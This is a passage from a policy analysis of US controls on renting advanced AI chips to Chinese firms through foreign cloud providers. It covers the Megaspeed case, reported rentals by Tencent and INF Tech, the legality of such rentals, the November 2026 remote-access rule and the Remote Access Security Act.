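Megaspeed kept buying chips for months after an American inspection, which might suggest that it did not fear punishment, though it had little to fear if it was only renting them out. The case gives mixed support to the home-government view, since Singapore investigated early and Malaysia late, and neither investigation had produced a public result.

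Several findings could change this assessment:

| Possible finding | Effect on the explanations |
|---|---|
| An independent inventory locates nearly all the chips | Megaspeed was mainly a rental business; the case is weaker evidence of smuggling |
| Thousands of the chips are in China | A firm with a great deal to lose diverted them anyway, which weakens the dependence view |
| Megaspeed lied to suppliers about its headquarters or users | Suppliers acted on false information, and Singapore's fraud law becomes more important |
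| Nvidia's files show that staff had clear evidence of diversion in 2024 | Nvidia lacked the will to act, not the information |
| Records show that Commerce held back the listing to help Nvidia | A large supplier can weaken the threat of punishment for its customers |

Some of this evidence may come soon. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The inventory matters most for estimates of smuggling, because Epoch AI's list of suspected diversions includes a large number of Megaspeed's chips. If those chips are still running in Malaysia and Indonesia, that part of the estimate will have to be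 lowered.

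## Whether cloud providers go beyond the letter of the rules

If Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and only rented them out, it did what many other cloud providers were doing openly. Until November 2026, BIS controlled the export of advanced chips but mostly did not restrict renting them. The rental market therefore shows whether providers follow the purpose of a control or only its text. A provider that cared about the purpose would have turned away large Chinese AI developers before any rule required it.

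### Who rented what

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the best-known rentals. At least eleven state-linked Chinese bodies sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Some of these purchases were very small. According to tender documents that Reuters found in 2024, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips.

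Commercial deals were much larger. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers for about $100 million from Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed's subsidiary. A $1.2 billion deal reported a month later gave the Chinese internet company Tencent the use of 15,000 Blackwell chips. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, names the provider as the Japanese company Datasection.

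| Chinese customer | Provider or place | Reported scale | Multiple of the November 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 7 |
| ByteDance | Several cloud companies, mainly in Southeast Asia | Not public | – |
| Alibaba | Data centres in Southeast Asia | Not public | – |
| Shenzhen University | Amazon, through an intermediary | $28,000 account | Far below 1 |

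The multiples assume that all the Blackwell chips have the B200's computing power.

ByteDance was probably the largest customer. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that ByteDance had "unfettered access" to chips outside China through cloud companies. SemiAnalysis also counted about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia, as much as Meta used worldwide to serve all its traffic at the start of 2024. Some of that capacity was for American companies, so the figure reflects the building boom more than Chinese demand.

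Nobody has measured how much American cloud computing China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that renting even a modest share could raise China's AI computing power by more than 60 percent. This is possible because China owns so little of its own, which King projects will be less than 5 percent of what the United States owns in 2026. If the figure were exactly 5 percent, renting 3 percent of the American total would add 60 percent to China's.

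Reporters have found hardly any cases of cloud providers refusing Chinese customers they could legally serve, though some may have done so quietly, since a refusal leaves no contract to discover. The clearest case of a company going beyond the law involves AI models instead of chips. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic stopped selling access to its models to any company majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever it was based. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and may benefit from cutting them off, while a cloud provider that did the same would only lose customers.

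Nvidia's 51 percent rule of November 2026 also went further than the law at the time. Stan reports that it was the first such limit Nvidia had imposed. But the US government was already preparing to act when Nvidia introduced it, so the rule is weak evidence that Nvidia valued the purpose of the controls for its own sake.

### Whether the earlier rentals were lawful

Most lawyers and analysts thought the cloud rentals were legal. Tan, writing in May 2026, called them "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States. The November rule has made this less certain because of its statements about earlier data-centre projects for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster considers those statements contestable.

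The permissive reading rests on opinions from 2009 and 2014 in which BIS placed cloud computing outside the EAR. According to Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had treated software the same way. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without this counting as an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

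The government's conduct fits this reading. According to Tan, BIS could have set remote-access conditions on chip exports to foreign data centres, but historically it did not. In August 2026 it was still mapping how Chinese companies "legally rent" Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

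BIS's best argument for the stricter reading is probably about the hardware, not the service. According to the November rule, a licence was already required to supply advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. If an Indonesian operator orders servers because a Shanghai company has agreed to rent all of them, no chips go to Shanghai, but the operator has arguably bought them for the Shanghai company. A seller that knew about the contract has arguably supplied them for that company too. On this reading, the old opinions protected the renting but not the shipment that made it possible. An operator that bought chips for general use and later rented them to a Chinese company would be in a much better position.

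BIS's wording supports both readings. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not cover rentals. But the licence conditions it published in the Federal Register (2026) in January required checks against "unauthorized remote access", so it evidently thought that some remote access was already forbidden. Those conditions applied only to licensed sales, though, and the controls on military uses could explain the phrase. The permissive reading seems the stronger of the two for an ordinary rental. The case for it is weaker when the chips were bought specifically for a single Chinese tenant.

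### Why doubt about the past affects future caution

American courts generally won't let an agency punish a company for conduct the agency had not clearly forbidden. A provider that relied on BIS's published opinions would therefore have a good defence against a fine, but not against being put on the Entity List.

The doubt also makes it riskier to apply for a licence. A provider that applies to keep a Chinese tenant has to tell BIS about the tenant, and perhaps about how it came to buy the chips. If it bought $100 million of servers for that tenant in 2024, the maximum civil fine would be $200 million. If applying raised the chance of that fine by even 5 percentage points, the expected cost would be $10 million. Many providers would then do better to end the contract quietly, or to keep the tenant and hope that nobody notices. BIS could remove this cost by promising not to penalise earlier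 rentals that applicants disclose, but it would have to give up any strong cases among them.

How BIS treats the earlier rentals will also affect how providers respond to later rules. If it punishes firms that followed its published opinions, other firms will learn that obeying the text does not keep them safe. Some will then refuse every Chinese customer, including those the rule allows, while others may decide that caution has no benefit. If BIS leaves the earlier rentals alone, it will confirm that providers may do whatever the text permits, which is how the market grew.

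### The choices before 17 February 2027

The 90-day provision applies to data centres that were giving Chinese companies computing power above the threshold before the rule appeared. A separate, conditional 30-day allowance covers shipments on their way when the rule took effect.

The 90-day deadline is tight because the provider must obtain the licence by then, not just apply for it. A standing presidential order gives the agencies that review export licences up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. A provider that spent December tracing its tenants' owners might therefore still be waiting for a licence when the deadline passes.

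The penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions" rather than a fine, probably because a data centre that keeps running the same machines for the same tenant exports nothing new.

The choices seem to differ greatly in profitability. The table compares them for a provider that rents 15,000 B200s to one Chinese company for $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, the figures reported for Tencent's deal.

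| Choice | What the provider keeps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a licence | The whole contract | BIS decides case by case and learns about the tenant |
| Stay under the threshold | 333 chips, worth about $27 million | The provider loses 98 percent of the contract |
| Separate Chinese tenants' machines from the rest | Other customers' business, with a clearer count of Chinese use | It does not raise the limit |
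| Replace the tenant | The chips | Large non-Chinese customers are hard to find outside the United States |
| Move the tenant to Chinese chips | The tenant | Chinese suppliers have few chips to export |

Replacing a tenant can be expensive even where demand is strong. Much of Southeast Asia's capacity is reserved for Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. A provider that ends such a contract early may owe damages unless the contract allows for a change in the law.

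The customer can also divide its demand among providers. If a Chinese company rents 333 B200s from each of ten unconnected providers, it has 3,330 chips, and none of the providers needs a licence under the remote-access rule if none has other Chinese tenants. This arrangement suits *inference*, which means running a finished model, because the company can put a copy of the model at every site. Training a large model is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Researchers at the think tank RAND, cited in chipbriefing's chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*, say that linking distant data centres is difficult but getting easier. If the customer linked the ten sites, they might count as one under the rule, but each provider would see only its own part.

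### What firms did around the rule

Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity before the law changed. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a 12 November account, based on three unnamed people, that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity abroad, other companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller AI developers were considering deals in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies had earlier begun negotiating for systems built on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The customers evidently expected providers to sell them whatever the law still allowed.

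Business slowed quickly after 19 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of 5 December, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure combines cancelled contracts with delayed ones, which may resume once BIS grants a licence. Some of these contracts probably depend on the bank loans that stalled in the same weeks.

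The most advanced Chinese models seem to have depended heavily on this market. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance primarily used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train theirs. SemiAnalysis now expects Chinese developers to bring training home and run more of their finished models abroad, where small inference clusters can stay under the threshold. That would be a large change. To train at home, developers would need enough chips in China, whether from Huawei, licensed sales or smugglers. The rule may therefore increase demand for smuggled chips even as it reduces rentals.

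### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been trying to close the gap for longer than BIS had. The House passed a first Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl. In the summer, chipbriefing said the bill was likely to pass the Senate. It had not become law by mid-November, when the Chinese companies in the Reuters account feared that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would make it more likely to pass.

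The bill would add certain kinds of remote access to the definition of an export. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, whereas the November rule still relies on controls on the hardware. The bill would not require BIS to issue rules under the new power. If it did issue them, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed, and BIS could impose civil and criminal penalties on those that didn't.

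The November rule covers much of what the bill would, but the bill would also apply to data centres inside the United States. Tan argues that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. They have probably preferred other countries so far because the US government can more easily collect intelligence at home. A law would also put BIS in a stronger legal position if a provider challenged its power to regulate remote access.

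Industry groups and some foreign governments oppose such a broad power over an international service. Tan also objects on strategic grounds, arguing that the United States can cut off rented computing only once and may want to save that threat for when it matters more. By November the administration had evidently decided not to wait.

### Whether providers defeated the purpose

Providers can argue that they did nothing underhand. BIS had published its opinion twice, Congress debated the gap in public, and the administration left it open. Several deals were reported in detail while they were running. It's also unclear which purpose providers should have served. Tan suggests that Washington may have had reasons to leave the market alone, such as watching Chinese developers, keeping them dependent on American technology and preserving a threat for later. Stan quotes Nvidia's version of the second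 reason: "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide." A cloud provider in Osaka could hardly be expected to know that the US government would later choose a different policy.

A rented chip also gives a customer less than a purchased one, because the provider can switch it off and it is of little use in a weapon that must work without a network connection.

Critics reply that none of this matters much for training AI models, which was the main concern, because a developer gets the same model from 15,000 rented chips as from 15,000 it owns. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the bill, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the American controls. Some providers also bought chips that their Chinese customers could not lawfully buy, in quantities that suited those customers, sometimes after signing a contract with them. The openness had limits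 too, since it was the *Financial Times* that identified Tencent as Datasection's customer.

Both sides are describing the same behaviour. Providers rented to Chinese companies while the rules allowed it, and began to hold back when the rules, Nvidia or their lenders gave them a reason to. There is hardly any sign that providers gave up lawful, profitable business to further the controls' purpose, though this is far from defiance. Tan's objection about scale weakens the charge against providers that served smaller customers, but not against those that served Tencent or ByteDance. INF Tech, for example, could adapt a leading model with its 2,300 chips, but would need far more to train a new one.

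### Conduct or ownership

Because the rule depends on where a tenant and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, a Chinese developer can escape it by changing its corporate structure. It may genuinely relocate, as the AI start-up Manus did when it moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Or it may set up a company abroad that has no Chinese parent on paper but rents computing power on its behalf. The second method would break the rule, but a provider might not detect it.

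The most direct evidence over the next year would be who takes over the machines that large Chinese tenants were using on 18 November 2026. If the new tenants are established companies with their own products, the rule has changed who uses the chips. If they are companies formed after the rule, with no customers of their own and with money from the same source as before, the rule has mostly changed the names on the contracts.

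Rental prices would help show whether Chinese customers have left, without relying on what tenants say about themselves. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese companies account for roughly a third of live capacity in the main Southeast Asian markets. If those companies leave, operators should have idle machines, and the hourly price of a B200 should fall in Johor compared with Texas or Frankfurt. If prices hold steady and data centres stay full without a visible influx of new customers, that would suggest the old users are still there. Researchers would have to allow for the new licence requirement on shipments to Malaysia, which limits supply and so tends to keep prices up.

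Licence figures would also help. If providers with large Chinese tenants intend to keep them lawfully, most should apply to BIS for licences. If few apply and few report losing tenants, either the tenants have changed their structure or the providers are ignoring the deadline. If Chinese companies begin renting on a large scale inside the United States, the rule will have left them their computing but moved it to a place where American officials can see more of it.
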